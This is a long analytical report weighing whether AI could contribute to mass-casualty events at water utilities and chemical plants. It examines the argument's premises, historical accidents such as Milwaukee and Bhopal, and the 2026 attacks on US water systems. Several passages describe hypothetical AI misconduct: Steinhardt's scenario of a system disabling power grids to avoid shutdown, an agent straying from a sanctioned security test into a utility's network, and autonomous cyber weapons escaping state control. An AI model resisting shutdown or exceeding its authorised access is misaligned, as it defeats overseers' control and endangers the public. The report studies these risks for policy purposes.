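# Low-probability AI catastrophes in water and chemical systems: the case for attention and the objections

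## What the claim says and which systems it concerns

Water utilities and chemical plants depend on computers that start pumps, open valves and measure out chemicals. Some AI researchers and officials argue that AI could contribute to an event at one of these sites that kills many people, and that this possibility deserves attention even if it is unlikely. Critics answer that such events have almost never happened and that money and concern should go to other problems. The dispute is mostly about general-purpose AI models, which write text and computer code on request, and agents, which are programs that use these models to carry out tasks on a computer, step by step, with little supervision.

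Writers on AI set very different thresholds for a "catastrophe". In this report, it means one event that kills 50 or more people or does at least $1 billion of damage, which is close to the threshold in some recent American AI laws. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses a much higher threshold, something like several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. A water disaster that killed 300 people would meet this report's threshold but fall far short of Chin's, so anyone comparing two experts' opinions has to check which threshold each used. This report's definition also requires the deaths or damage to come from a single event. *Catastrophic AI Scenarios* (Eisenpress, 2024), a page of examples from the Future of Life Institute, illustrates the danger of AI cyberattacks with $6.9 billion of losses from cybercrime in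 2021, but that sum combines a great many separate crimes and doesn't show how many large single events there were.

### The argument and its four premises

Stated as an argument, the claim runs like this:

1. Severe harm is physically possible: a water or chemical system that runs wrongly can kill people or do damage on that scale.
2. AI makes such harm more likely than it would otherwise be.
3. The probability that results is not negligible.
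4. The attention that proponents ask for costs less than the harm it averts.

The conclusion that the risk warrants attention depends on all four premises, so a critic can defeat the argument by refuting any one of them. If a waterworks never holds enough of any chemical to poison the town, the software's capability makes no difference. If AI helps a plant's defenders as much as its attackers, the danger may not grow. A tenfold increase raises a one-in-a-billion chance to only one in a hundred million. Spending on a sizeable risk can be a poor use of money if the proposed remedy barely reduces it. The later sections examine the premises in this order.

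Much of the published argument supports only one premise. A test in which a model finds software flaws is evidence about whether AI helps attackers, but not about how much harm an attacker could do to a city by controlling a pump. A list of deadly industrial accidents shows how much harm is possible, but not whether AI would help someone cause it.

### Inside a water utility and a chemical plant

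A water utility takes water from a river, reservoir or well, filters it, adds small amounts of chemicals and pumps it to tanks and homes. One of these chemicals is chlorine, which kills germs. A sensor in the pipe measures the chlorine level, and a small industrial computer called a programmable logic controller (PLC) compares the reading with a target that an operator has set. If the target is 1 milligram per litre and the sensor reads 0.8, the controller speeds up the dosing pump a little, then checks again. Similar control loops regulate the pressure in the pipes and the water level in the tanks.

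Operators watch all this on screens, where they change targets and answer alarms. The sensors, controllers, screens and the network linking them make up the control system, which the industry also calls operational technology. Staff use the office network to read email, send bills and plan repairs. Engineers try to keep the two networks apart, but they are often connected in some way because managers want production figures in the office and equipment suppliers want to service machines remotely. Sites vary widely in how well they guard that connection.

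A chemical plant has more of the same parts and usually less time to respond to a fault, because a reaction can overheat in minutes. It therefore has a safety system, separate from normal control and with its own sensors and logic, used only to shut the process down when pressure, temperature or level passes a limit. The plant also has backup devices with no computer in them, such as a relief valve that a spring holds shut until the pressure forces it open. Water utilities tend to have less of this equipment. They rely more on alarms, samples that staff take by hand, and delay, since treated water often sits in a tank for hours before anyone drinks it.

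The last resort is manual operation, in which staff bypass the controllers, turn valves by hand and read physical gauges. An experienced crew may be able to run a small waterworks this way for days, but at a large chemical plant manual operation mostly means bringing the process to a safe stop.

A wrong command causes a disaster only if it reaches equipment that moves, that equipment can do something dangerous, and the safety system and the people on shift all miss the problem or react too late. Believers and sceptics can disagree about the facts at each of these steps.

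The claim concerns plants that already hold dangerous chemicals in bulk. Most writing about AI and chemicals is instead about whether a model could teach a person to make a chemical weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries, covers weapons and cyberattacks under separate headings. Evidence about weapon-making knowledge does not show whether a factory's controllers are secure.

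### Three routes by which AI could contribute

Discussions often merge three different scenarios. One is misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. For example, someone who wants to damage a utility might get a model's help with the parts he cannot do himself. Researchers call the resulting increase in his reach, speed or chance of success "uplift."

Runaway AI, which requires no such person, occurs when an AI system takes actions that its operators did not authorize and do not stop in time. For example, a company might ask an agent to test the security of the company's network, and the agent might continue into the network of a utility that the company supplies.

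A plant that uses AI on purpose can also be harmed by the AI's mistakes. Suppose a utility lets a model set the chlorine target from weather and river data. A storm brings in water unlike anything in the model's training data, and the model picks a bad dose. Nobody attacked the plant, and the model stayed within the authority the utility gave it. If the model had changed a setting that its operators had told it to leave alone, the case would count as runaway AI.

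Chin offers a way to separate these cases by asking whether anyone intends the harm, whether the model succeeds at something unwanted or fails at something wanted, and whether a human or an AI acts. Misuse involves a malicious human and a competent model. In a runaway case the model is also competent, but it is the AI that acts, and it may do so without anyone intending harm. A plant error is a failure of competence. Chin's six catastrophic risks, which range from weapons and cyber offence to geopolitical conflict, don't include ordinary plant errors, and most writing on AI catastrophe gives them less attention than the other two.

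Bengio and colleagues discuss this kind of failure under the heading of reliability. They find that current techniques reduce failure rates, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require, and that an agent's mistakes leave people fewer chances to step in. They treat "loss of control" separately, defining it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Runaway AI in the sense used here requires much less. An agent that staff switch off an hour too late, after it has done its damage, would qualify. An expert could therefore consistently worry about runaway AI in this sense while thinking permanent loss of control is fantasy.

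Some scenarios fit more than one category. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that states have reason to build autonomous cyber weapons and might then lose control of them. Building the weapon is misuse, or at least preparation for it, and the loss of control makes it a runaway case. They expect states to aim such weapons at "electricity, fuel and water", because threatening civilians is a strong means of coercion. On this account, the makers of a runaway system would already have aimed it at a waterworks. The argument depends on a forecast about what governments will choose to build. Dubber and Lazar reported no public evidence that any state had deployed a fully autonomous weapon of this kind.

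The distinction between the routes matters because they differ in evidence and remedies. Past attacks and tests of models' hacking skill are relevant to misuse, while the record of industrial accidents and software failures is better evidence about plant errors. Screening an AI company's customers might stop a malicious user, but it would not stop a respectable utility from trusting a model too much.

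### Base rates, tail scenarios and expected loss

A base rate is how often an event has happened in a defined group of cases over a defined time. A commuter whose train came late on 6 of the last 120 working mornings has a base rate of 5 percent. The choice of group changes the answer. If 10 of those mornings were snowy and the train was late on 4 of them, the rate for snowy mornings is 40 percent. If the railway brings in a new timetable, the old figure becomes less reliable but is still somewhat useful. Estimating a base rate for water systems involves the same two problems: deciding which incidents to count, including whether to include the attacks of 2026, and judging how much AI has changed the conditions in which past incidents happened.

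A tail scenario is an outcome far worse and far rarer than the usual one. Most kitchen fires only ruin a pan, but a very few burn down the building, and someone who has seen a dozen small fires has learned almost nothing about how often that happens. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on analysing risks from advanced AI, lists disruption of critical infrastructure among the possible catastrophes. It gives interference in transport systems as an example and describes the tail properties of the losses as unknown.

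Expected loss is the probability of an event multiplied by the loss if it happens. If a bicycle costs $800 and the chance of theft is 5 percent a year, the expected loss is $40 a year. The owner will actually lose either $800 or nothing, but the figure is useful for deciding whether a lock is worth its price.

The same arithmetic shows how much of the expected loss can come from rare, extreme outcomes. Take an invented country in which the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in a water or chemical system is 1 in 1,000 each year. If every such catastrophe does $1 billion of damage, the expected loss is $1 million a year. If instead nine in ten do $1 billion of damage and one in ten does $50 billion, the average loss per catastrophe is $5.9 billion and the expected loss is $5.9 million a year. About 85 percent of that comes from the $50 billion outcome. These inputs are all made up, and they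 leave out the question of how to count deaths. But the example shows why two people who agree that a catastrophe is a 1-in-1,000 event can still differ almost sixfold in the loss they expect.

### Who has made the claim, and in what words

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, made an early version of the claim that mentions water by name. In a passage on cyberwarfare, they warn that attacks could destroy "electric grids and water supply systems" and that AI could make such attacks deadlier. Their example is the Russian military's 2015 attack on the Ukrainian power grid, which left more than 200,000 people without electricity for several hours. A temporary outage is weak support for the claim that attacks could destroy these systems.

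In the same passage, Hendrycks and colleagues concede that physically damaging infrastructure takes a high degree of skill, perhaps more than anyone but a state can muster, and that such attacks are rare because they amount to acts of war. They worry that AI might help attackers stay hidden, so that fear of retaliation no longer deters them. They describe their method as asking "what could go wrong?" instead of waiting for a catastrophe, which is a sensible way to collect scenarios but leaves open how likely any of them is. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) also touches on plant error in its own summary of the paper, advising against AI systems "overseeing critical infrastructure, unless proven safe".

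Later the same year, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tried to supply the missing detail in *GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives* (Steinhardt, 2023). He wrote four scenarios around an imagined system called GPT2030++, a successor to OpenAI's GPT-4 with superhuman hacking skill, human-level planning and the ability to copy itself. In one, a system with an overriding drive to gather information foresees that people will shut it down, and disables power grids and communication networks before they can. In another, a government's cyberattack spreads far beyond its target. He had in mind outcomes on the scale of human extinction or the permanent loss of key infrastructure, well above the threshold of 50 deaths.

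Steinhardt gave each scenario between a 3 and a 20 percent chance that something like it was possible, assuming a system like GPT2030++ exists. This is a weaker claim than giving each scenario that chance of happening, and he said that none of the four was likely because each was too specific. He also reported that the hacking and bioweapon scenarios were harder than he had expected once he looked into the details, which moderately lowered his estimate of catastrophe. Scenarios that nobody has worked through in the same way, such as poisoning a water supply, may also be harder than they sound, because a short description leaves out obstacles such as safety systems, storage tanks and night-shift staff.

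*Catastrophic AI misuse*, published by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers with social impact, treats engineered pathogens as the main danger and does not discuss water systems or chemical plants. The organisation judges that even the most damaging cyberattacks "wouldn't approach an extinction-level event", and expects any existential danger from them to come through some other weapon. That view is compatible with a cyberattack that kills several hundred people, but it means that general alarm about AI supports the claim about water less than a quick reading suggests.

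A survey on the same page has a similar limit. Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how concerned they were about AI letting dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and 73 percent expressed substantial or extreme concern. They noted that the answers could not be used to tell whether respondents thought the scenario especially likely or only especially disastrous, which is the distinction most needed in a debate about low-probability events.

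Bengio and colleagues come closest to the wording "unlikely, but worth attention". They report that some experts find loss-of-control scenarios implausible, while others think them likely enough to "merit attention due to their high potential severity". They do not try to settle this disagreement. They also include attacks on critical infrastructure among the things that AI can help malicious actors do. Their evidence stops before December 2025, so their judgment that then-current systems lacked the abilities for loss of control applies to an older generation of models.

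Dubber and Lazar come closer to water systems than most. They borrow the jurist Richard Posner's definition of catastrophic risks as events of "low or unknown probability" that inflict enormous losses, and they complain that AI safety researchers have shown catastrophe to be conceivable without giving anyone guidance to act on. But a low probability can be small enough to set aside, while an unknown one is a reason to investigate.

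### What "warrants attention" could mean

The phrase covers at least three demands of very different strength. The mildest is to monitor the risk by collecting incident reports, testing new models for relevant skills, and paying somebody to keep track. A stronger one is to spend money on protecting the plants by better separating control systems from office networks, installing safety systems that work independently, and having staff practise manual operation. Dubber and Lazar ask for this when they recommend "analogue redundancy", meaning backups that work without computers. The strongest is to restrict AI models. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed that companies offer dangerous capabilities only through controlled cloud services, screen their customers, and show that a model poses minimal risk of catastrophe before letting anyone download it.

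An objection to restricting models may not apply to monitoring. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, counts catastrophic misuse among the ways AI could go very badly, but opposes broad restrictions based on hypothetical risks, partly out of concern that they would concentrate power in a few hands. It calls instead for safety rules "narrowly tailored to address specific measurable risks". Such rules need measurements, which is a reason to monitor. 80,000 Hours, which is more worried, also says that reducing misuse does not necessarily require stopping AI development.

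Bengio and colleagues call the general difficulty an "evidence dilemma": policymakers may entrench ineffective measures if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data. The dilemma is most serious for restrictions on models, which are costly if the fear turns out to be mistaken. It is less serious for protecting plants, because a plant that can run by hand is also better prepared for storms, power cuts and ordinary equipment failure. Monitoring costs little and produces some of the missing evidence, but it prevents harm only if someone acts on the findings.

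Suppose a protection programme in the invented country costs $1.5 million a year and halves the chance of catastrophe. If the expected loss is $1 million a year, the programme averts $500,000 of it, which is less than the programme costs. If the rare $50 billion outcome is possible and the expected loss is $5.9 million, the programme averts nearly $3 million and is worth its cost. A restriction on AI models that costs the economy $500 million a year isn't worth its cost in either case, even if it removes the danger entirely. Its supporters would have to justify it mainly by how much it reduces other dangers, such as engineered pathogens.

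## Working out how much harm is physically possible

The calculations so far depend on the assumption that a waterworks or chemical plant can kill 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. Accidents are the best check on that assumption. Water and chemicals behave the same way whether an operator or software opened the valve, so an accident shows roughly how much harm a site can cause, though not that anyone could cause the same harm through a computer. In all four accidents below, much of the harm depended on people and equipment that no software controlled.

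### What limits a chemical overdose in a water system

Physical limits constrain how much harm a hacker could do by turning up the dose of a treatment chemical to poison a town, a scenario often pictured by people who worry about water systems. The simplest limit is dilution, since an amount of chemical that would ruin a glass of water has little effect in the volume a waterworks treats. The utility also keeps a limited stock of each chemical, so an overdose ends when the tank runs dry. A dosing pump has a top speed that software can't override, and a careful designer can choose a pump too small to do serious harm.

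Storage also limits harm, because a bad batch mixes with water treated earlier and staff have hours to catch it. Residents complain if the water smells or tastes wrong, and a crew that knows about a problem can isolate a tank or switch to manual operation. These limits vary by site and are weaker at a small works with one operator and little storage.

In 2021 an operator at a water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, saw the setting for one chemical jump far above normal and changed it back. *Hack exposes vulnerability of cash-strapped U.S. water plants* (Bajak, Suderman and Lush, 2021) described the incident as a hacker's botched attempt to poison the water supply. *Officials Worried About Wyoming’s Vulnerability to Water Supply Cyberattacks* (Cowboy State Daily, 2021), which drew on an Associated Press story, added that the plant had other safeguards and that the public was never really at risk.

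An accident at Camelford in Cornwall, England, bypassed most of these limits in July 1988. A relief driver emptied a tanker of aluminium sulphate, which waterworks use to clear cloudy water, into the wrong tank. From there the chemical flowed into the water supply of about 20,000 people. The driver didn't know the site, and nobody was there to check what he did. The load never passed through the dosing pump, so the pump's size didn't limit the dose. Staff took days to work out the cause, and the water authority took more than two weeks to tell the public.

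Residents reported vomiting, rashes and mouth ulcers. There were no confirmed deaths in the days that followed, and doctors and officials have argued for decades about whether the water did lasting harm. So a treatment chemical can reach thousands of taps in amounts that make people ill. But this required a lorry, a delivery by hand and a long silence from the authority, and the toll was still far below 50 deaths.

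### The objection that nobody can poison a water supply by hacking

Some sceptics go further and call it effectively impossible to introduce a toxin by hacking. Second-hand accounts attribute this claim to Virginia "Ginger" Wright, a program manager at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Her written testimony to a House subcommittee in May 2026 doesn't contain it, so the claim has to be judged on its merits. In *Testimony of Virginia Wright*, Wright (2026) argues more narrowly that water utilities have been very successful at limiting the effects of cyberattacks by switching to manual operation, and that this has saved lives, though she doesn't identify a case in which it did.

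The claim about toxins is strong if taken literally, because a hacker can only command equipment that exists. A hacker can't add arsenic to the water, for example, if no tank on the site holds any. The claim is weaker if "toxin" includes chemicals the utility already keeps, because whether it holds then depends on the size of the pump, the stock and the storage at each site.

An earlier statement by the same engineer suggests that sites do differ in this way. In *Testimony of Virginia Wright*, which is mostly about hydropower, Wright (2024) describes a method called Cyber-Informed Engineering. Engineers assume that an intruder has got through the digital defences, list the worst things he could do, and look for a physical control that would prevent or soften each one. Some of these controls are analogue, so a hacker can't reach them. The method would have little point if every plant were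 already safe by design. Her 2026 testimony reports that 66 percent of the Idaho water projects with money from one state loan fund committed to using the method for 2026, and 85 percent for 2027. These figures are encouraging for Idaho, but they cover only new projects in one state.

Nobody has tested the claim on a full-size plant either. Since 2013, Idaho National Laboratory and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) have run a test site with about 450 feet of water main for studying contamination and recovery. The laboratory began installing a control system there only this fiscal year, and the treatment equipment is still only planned. Wright argues that digital models can't replace a full-scale physical test. The judgment "effectively impossible" therefore rests on engineering principles. It is probably right about poisons brought in from outside, but it doesn't cover the two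 ways water systems have done most harm.

### Untreated water in Milwaukee and Walkerton

Rivers, lakes and wells contain germs, and a waterworks exists largely to remove them. If treatment fails, people can fall ill without anyone adding anything to the water, so the chemical stock and the size of the pump don't limit the harm.

This happened in Milwaukee, Wisconsin, in the spring of 1993, when one of the city's two treatment plants failed to filter out *Cryptosporidium*, a parasite that causes severe diarrhoea and survives chlorine. *Costs of Illness in the 1993 Waterborne Cryptosporidium Outbreak, Milwaukee, Wisconsin* (Corso, Kramer and colleagues, 2003) reports that an estimated 403,000 of the area's roughly 1.6 million people fell ill, and that hospitals admitted 4,400 of them.

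Filtration was the main barrier against this parasite, so when it failed, people had little other protection. There had been a warning sign, as the plant's treated water had been unusually cloudy for two weeks before officials recognised the outbreak, according to an incident summary from IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers. Officials noticed the outbreak because so many people were missing from schools and workplaces. The order to boil water came two days later.

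Estimates of the deaths in Milwaukee range from 50 to more than 100. Hoxie, Davis and colleagues (1997), in *Cryptosporidiosis-associated mortality following a massive waterborne outbreak in Milwaukee, Wisconsin*, searched death certificates for the disease. They found 4 in the two years or so before the outbreak and 54 in the two years after it, a difference of 50. Corso and colleagues estimate 69 deaths, mostly among people with AIDS. *Cryptosporidiosis*, a review from 2022, gives a figure of more than 100. All of these estimates reach this report's threshold for a catastrophe, though the lowest only just does.

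Corso and colleagues put the cost of illness at $96.2 million in 1993 dollars, two-thirds of which was lost working time. They left out lawsuits, bottled water, business losses and the value of the lives lost. In today's dollars the figure is more than twice as high, but still well below $1 billion.

Walkerton, a farming town in Ontario, Canada, had a much smaller outbreak with a far higher death rate. In May 2000, heavy rain washed cattle manure containing dangerous *E. coli* bacteria into a shallow well. Chlorine kills these bacteria easily, but the well's chlorine dose was too low. The operators were supposed to measure the chlorine every day, but they often didn't and wrote invented readings in the log. A laboratory reported contamination to the utility but not to the health authority, and the utility's manager hid the results when health officials asked. Seven people died and about 2,300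 fell ill.

The public inquiry into the Walkerton outbreak concluded that continuous automatic monitors on the well would have prevented it. This complicates the argument about computers in water systems, because more automation would have saved lives.

About 1 in 330 of those who fell ill in Walkerton died, compared with roughly 1 in 5,800 in Milwaukee, using the estimate of 69 deaths there. An outbreak as large as Milwaukee's with Walkerton's death rate would kill more than 1,000 people. This crude calculation may overstate the danger, because a large city has more people checking its chlorine than Walkerton had, and most outbreaks are far smaller and milder. The 2022 review reports more than 444 *Cryptosporidium* outbreaks in the United States between 2009 and 2017, many of them in swimming pools, which together caused 7,465 cases and one death.

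Large outbreaks still happen in rich countries. In 2010, about 27,000 of the 59,000 people in Östersund, Sweden, reported symptoms after the same parasite got into the public water supply, according to *Outbreak of Cryptosporidium hominis in northern Sweden*. At Milwaukee's death rate, an outbreak of that size would kill about five people.

### Loss of pressure and loss of supply

An attacker who can't poison the water may still be able to cut off the supply. Water pipes leak, normally outwards because the pressure inside is higher. If the pressure drops, dirty water from the surrounding soil can get in. The FBI and EPA warned of this in *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), after attacks on American utilities in July 2026, some of which caused flooding or loss of pressure. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity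 agency, reported boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation in its alert on the same activity.

So far the damage from such failures has been small. The worst case that summer was at a pump station in Georgia, where the pressure fell and the risk of contamination rose, according to the Idaho Statesman's *Cyberattacks struck the U.S. this summer. Could Idaho be targeted?* In Braham, Minnesota, a pump stopped, and the town's 1,700 or so residents used water from a storage tank. Crews took manual control and restored the flow within a couple of hours, according to NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran war?* (2026).

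A longer outage would be more serious. Hospitals need water for kidney dialysis, for sterilising instruments and often for cooling, and patients can't wait until the following week. *US EPA Water Security Test Bed* (Goodrich and Reese, 2021) lists hospitals, prisons and nursing homes as places to protect in advance. Firefighters need pressure at the hydrants, but losing it would cause deaths only if a serious fire started during the outage and crews couldn't bring enough water by truck.

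For a single town, the toll depends on how long the water is off and on bad luck. An outage would probably have to last many days in a large city, and outlast the hospitals' reserves, to kill fifty people. None of the accidents and attacks described here came close to that. These deaths would also be hard to count, because patients who die after missing a treatment are usually very ill already.

### Why a chemical plant is different

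Most of the limits on harm in a water system do not apply at a plant that stores a toxic chemical in bulk. The chemical is already concentrated and on site. If it escapes as a gas, the wind carries it to the neighbours within minutes, without it first passing through a storage tank where staff could take a sample.

The worst industrial accident in history happened at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. On the night of 2 December 1984, an operator noticed a small leak of methyl isocyanate, a very toxic ingredient, and rising pressure in a storage tank. Water had got into the tank, apparently through a faulty valve, and the contents were heating up. At about one in the morning a safety valve gave way, and more than 40 tons of gas spread over the city as people slept.

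*The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (Broughton, 2005) puts immediate deaths at about 3,800. It also cites estimates of up to 10,000 deaths in the first few days and 15,000 to 20,000 premature deaths over the next two decades. A later review, *A comparative assessment of major international disasters*, repeats that range. The lowest of these figures is 76 times the threshold of 50 deaths.

The plant had equipment to prevent this, and three pieces of it were out of service on the same night:

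- Staff had drained the coolant from the refrigeration unit that kept the tank cold, to use it elsewhere in the plant.
- They had switched off the scrubber, which neutralises escaping gas, three weeks earlier.
- The flare, which burns gas off before it can spread, had been out of action for three months.

The plant was losing money. Its owners were trying to sell it and had cut staffing, training and maintenance. A slum stood beside the site, the city had no emergency plan for mass casualties, and doctors didn't know which gas had poisoned their patients.

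Union Carbide, the American parent company, blamed sabotage, but Broughton reports that numerous independent sources have discredited that theory. Who let the water in matters little for judging how much physical harm was possible. If the cooling, the scrubber and the flare had all been working, the same water might have caused a much smaller release. The quantity in the tank also mattered. According to *The export of hazardous industries in 2015*, large German and Japanese companies refused to store this chemical in big tanks. Storing less of a poison lowers the maximum harm a plant can do, and a hacker cannot raise that maximum.

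Bhopal is therefore evidence about the extreme case. An intruder at a well-run plant would have to defeat several protections that Bhopal's managers had already given up. Chemical leaks can also kill people without reaching the threshold. *Sudden deaths due to accidental leakage of Lindane from a storage tank* mentions a styrene gas leak in the Indian city of Visakhapatnam that killed 12 people and injured hundreds in May 2020.

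All this makes the safety system the most important equipment on the site. As long as it stays separate from the ordinary controllers, an intruder who takes them over can spoil a batch but can't prevent a shutdown. That separation can fail, as it did in the Triton attack of 2017, when intruders got into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. CISA has described attackers disabling shutdown and alarm functions in industrial controllers without the operators' knowledge, according to a legal summary published by Mondaq (2026). A spring-loaded relief valve can't be disabled this way, but it only stops a tank from bursting and doesn't make the contents harmless. At Bhopal, a safety valve opened and the gas escaped because none of the equipment beyond the valve was working.

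Bhopal also shows a weakness in measuring damage by money, because a threshold based only on payments would have missed it. Union Carbide paid $470 million in compensation, less than half of the $1 billion threshold, and families of the dead received $2,200 on average. Broughton notes that if the company had paid at the rate American courts were awarding to asbestos victims, the total would have exceeded the $10 billion that covered its worth and insurance.

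### Many sites failing at once

Unlike power grids, most water systems aren't connected to each other. The United States has more than 150,000 separate water and wastewater systems, so contaminated water in one town usually doesn't reach the next. A local failure could become a national one mainly if many sites shared a weakness, such as the same model of controller, the same contractor or a badly protected connection.

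The FBI and EPA noted that several of the American water utilities attacked in July 2026 had similar networks set up by outside companies, which could let an attacker repeat one success at those companies' other customers. CISA warned that contractors sometimes install connections that appear in no records, so even a well-run utility may not know about them. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports that the agency counted more than 100 systems targeted that month, most often through the same weakness.

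Water Technology's *FBI issues water infrastructure cyber-attack warning* (2026) reports that these controllers are also common in food factories, chemical plants and oil and gas facilities. Rob Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, told NPR that he knew of victims in sectors other than water and couldn't recall another time when attacks had affected operations at so many targets at once.

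The invented country from the first section shows why sharing a controller matters. Suppose it has 400 small waterworks that use the same controller, each serving 5,000 people, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance every year of losing its supply for five days. If they fail independently, the country has 0.4 outages a year on average, and the chance of all 400 failing together is negligible. If they can fail only through one flaw in the shared controller, the average is still 0.4 a year, but all 400 fail together, once in a thousand years on average, and 2 million people lose their water for five days.

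If a day without water costs $100 per person, another invented figure, one outage costs $2.5 million. All 400 together cost $1 billion, which just reaches the threshold. If crews at nine sites in ten restore water by hand within hours, as Braham's crew did, the total falls to about $100 million. The country's $50 billion outcome is much harder to reach this way, since the same 2 million people would have to go without water for 250 days. It would have to come from something else, perhaps a toxic release next to a city or the destruction of equipment that takes months to replace.

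Neighbouring towns normally lend each other crews, pumps and tanker trucks, but they can't if they are all in trouble at once. A contractor who looks after 50 utilities also can't visit them all on the same day. A problem that would last five hours if it hit one town could therefore last days in some towns if it hit many together.

Shared software can also help defenders. In October 2024 the security company Censys found almost 400 operator screens for water systems exposed on the internet, all running the same software. It told the supplier and the EPA, and by May 2025 fewer than 6 percent were still open to outsiders, Wright reports. She also proposes that the government test widely used components, because thousands of utilities have no way to judge the security of what they buy.

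The attacks of July 2026 reached fewer than one in a thousand American systems, and the Idaho Statesman describes the damage as fairly minor. The attacks are good evidence that somebody can disrupt many sites at once, but they give little reason to think it would be easy to keep many sites down for days while crews are turning valves by hand.

### Which scenarios reach the threshold

A coordinated failure through one shared weakness counts here as one event. On that basis, the evidence sorts the scenarios as follows.

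| Scenario | Closest case | 50 deaths or $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone puts a foreign poison in the water | None | No |
| Overdose of a treatment chemical at one waterworks | Camelford | Very unlikely |
| Untreated water in a small town | Walkerton, 7 deaths | No |
| Untreated water in a large city | Milwaukee, roughly 50 to more than 100 deaths | Yes, by a small margin |
| One utility without water for hours | Braham | No |
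| Hundreds of utilities without water for days | None; the attacks of July 2026 were brief | Possible, if manual operation fails widely |
| Toxic release from a chemical plant beside homes | Bhopal, at least 3,800 deaths | Yes, with a large stock and several failed protections |

The first premise of the argument is therefore true, but for fewer sites than the phrase "water and chemical systems" suggests. Sceptics are largely right to doubt that a hacker could poison a town. They have a weaker case if they conclude that nothing at these sites can kill many people, because a filtration failure and a gas leak have each done so.

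The amount of harm possible in water systems could also increase. Much of the protection comes from old equipment that people can still work by hand, and Wright warns that utilities could lose the ability to do this as they modernise. A town that replaces its hand-operated valves with ones that only a computer can move may save money every year but be much worse off if the computer fails.

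## Reading the historical record and the objection from low base rates

The deaths in Milwaukee, Walkerton and Bhopal came from accidents and neglect. Deliberate attacks on the control systems of water and chemical sites, which date back to at least 2000, have done far less harm. Sceptics treat this record as their best evidence. It makes a very high risk hard to believe, but 25 years is a short time to look for a rare event.

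### Attacks from 2000 to 2024

One of the earliest documented attacks was in Maroochy Shire, in Queensland, Australia. In early 2000, a man took remote control of the council's sewage pumping stations dozens of times over about two months. He had worked for the company that installed the controls, and the council had turned him down for a job. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage ran into parks, waterways and the grounds of a hotel, killing marine life but no people. A court sent him to prison for two years. Because he already knew the equipment, the case is weak evidence of what a stranger could do.

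Triton, the 2017 intrusion into the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant, came closer to disaster. The safety system shut the plant down twice that summer, and engineers found the intruders after the second shutdown. Nothing toxic was released and no one was injured. American prosecutors later charged an employee of a Russian government research institute. Investigators generally think the intruders set off the shutdown by mistake, so it remains unclear what they meant to do with their access.

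The Oldsmar incident of 2021 may not have been an attack. In 2023 the FBI said it could not confirm that a targeted intrusion caused the jump in the chemical setting. Al Braithwaite, the former city manager, called it a "non-event" and thought an employee had probably changed the setting by accident. Lists of cyberattacks on water systems still often include Oldsmar as an attempted mass poisoning.

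There is better evidence of intent from Israel. In *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, Nikita Shah of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, lists an Iranian attempt in April 2020 to poison Israel's water supply by raising chlorine levels. No poisoning followed. She also lists attacks on agricultural pumps in Israel that July and on American water systems going back to 2013.

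On 25 November 2023, hackers calling themselves the Cyber Av3ngers reportedly shut down a pump on a drinking-water supply line in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, according to Sophos' *Iranian Cyber Av3ngers Compromise Unitronics Systems*. They left an anti-Israel message on the equipment, some of which was Israeli-made. CISA's *IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* attributes the wider campaign to hackers affiliated with the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The Aliquippa crew took the controller offline and ran the station by hand.

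Hammer's newsletter article *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*, which draws on agency documents, reports that the same campaign compromised at least 75 controllers in the United States, at least 34 of them at water and wastewater systems. He also describes a January 2024 attack in Muleshoe, Texas, in which a group linked to Russia made a storage tank overflow for 30 to 45 minutes. According to Hammer, no cyberattack has delivered contaminated water to an American tap. He is one writer, not an official source, but none of the cases above contradicts him.

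### The American attacks of 2026

The war between the United States and Iran began in February 2026. On 7 April, EPA (2026) and three other federal agencies warned that hackers affiliated with Iran were already disrupting equipment at some American water systems. A week earlier, the water plant in Minot, North Dakota, had reported a ransomware attack, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The attackers' only contact with the city was a letter on a screen, and they made no direct demand for money.

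The largest wave came on 26 and 27 July, when attackers hit more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. Braham's plant stopped. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Plymouth, a city of about 80,000, lost cellular communications at two water towers and several sewage pumping stations but kept operating by hand. The attack also affected automated controls in South St. Paul and Maple Plain. Both kept their services running, though Maple Plain declared a local state of emergency.

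Published counts of the attacks differ, partly because they count different things:

- The FBI and EPA announced on 30 July that utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents.
- A week later, CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* put the number at a dozen or more, citing unnamed sources.
- A CSIS tally by state, which Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran’s Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026) reproduces, comes to 51 attacks in five states, 36 of them in Minnesota.
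- CISA's figure, which Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks* quotes, is "over 100 internet-exposed systems" targeted during July.

The last of these is easy to misread, because one utility can have several exposed systems and an attacker can target a system without stopping it. Shah refers to 100 affected municipalities, which is more than CISA's sentence supports.

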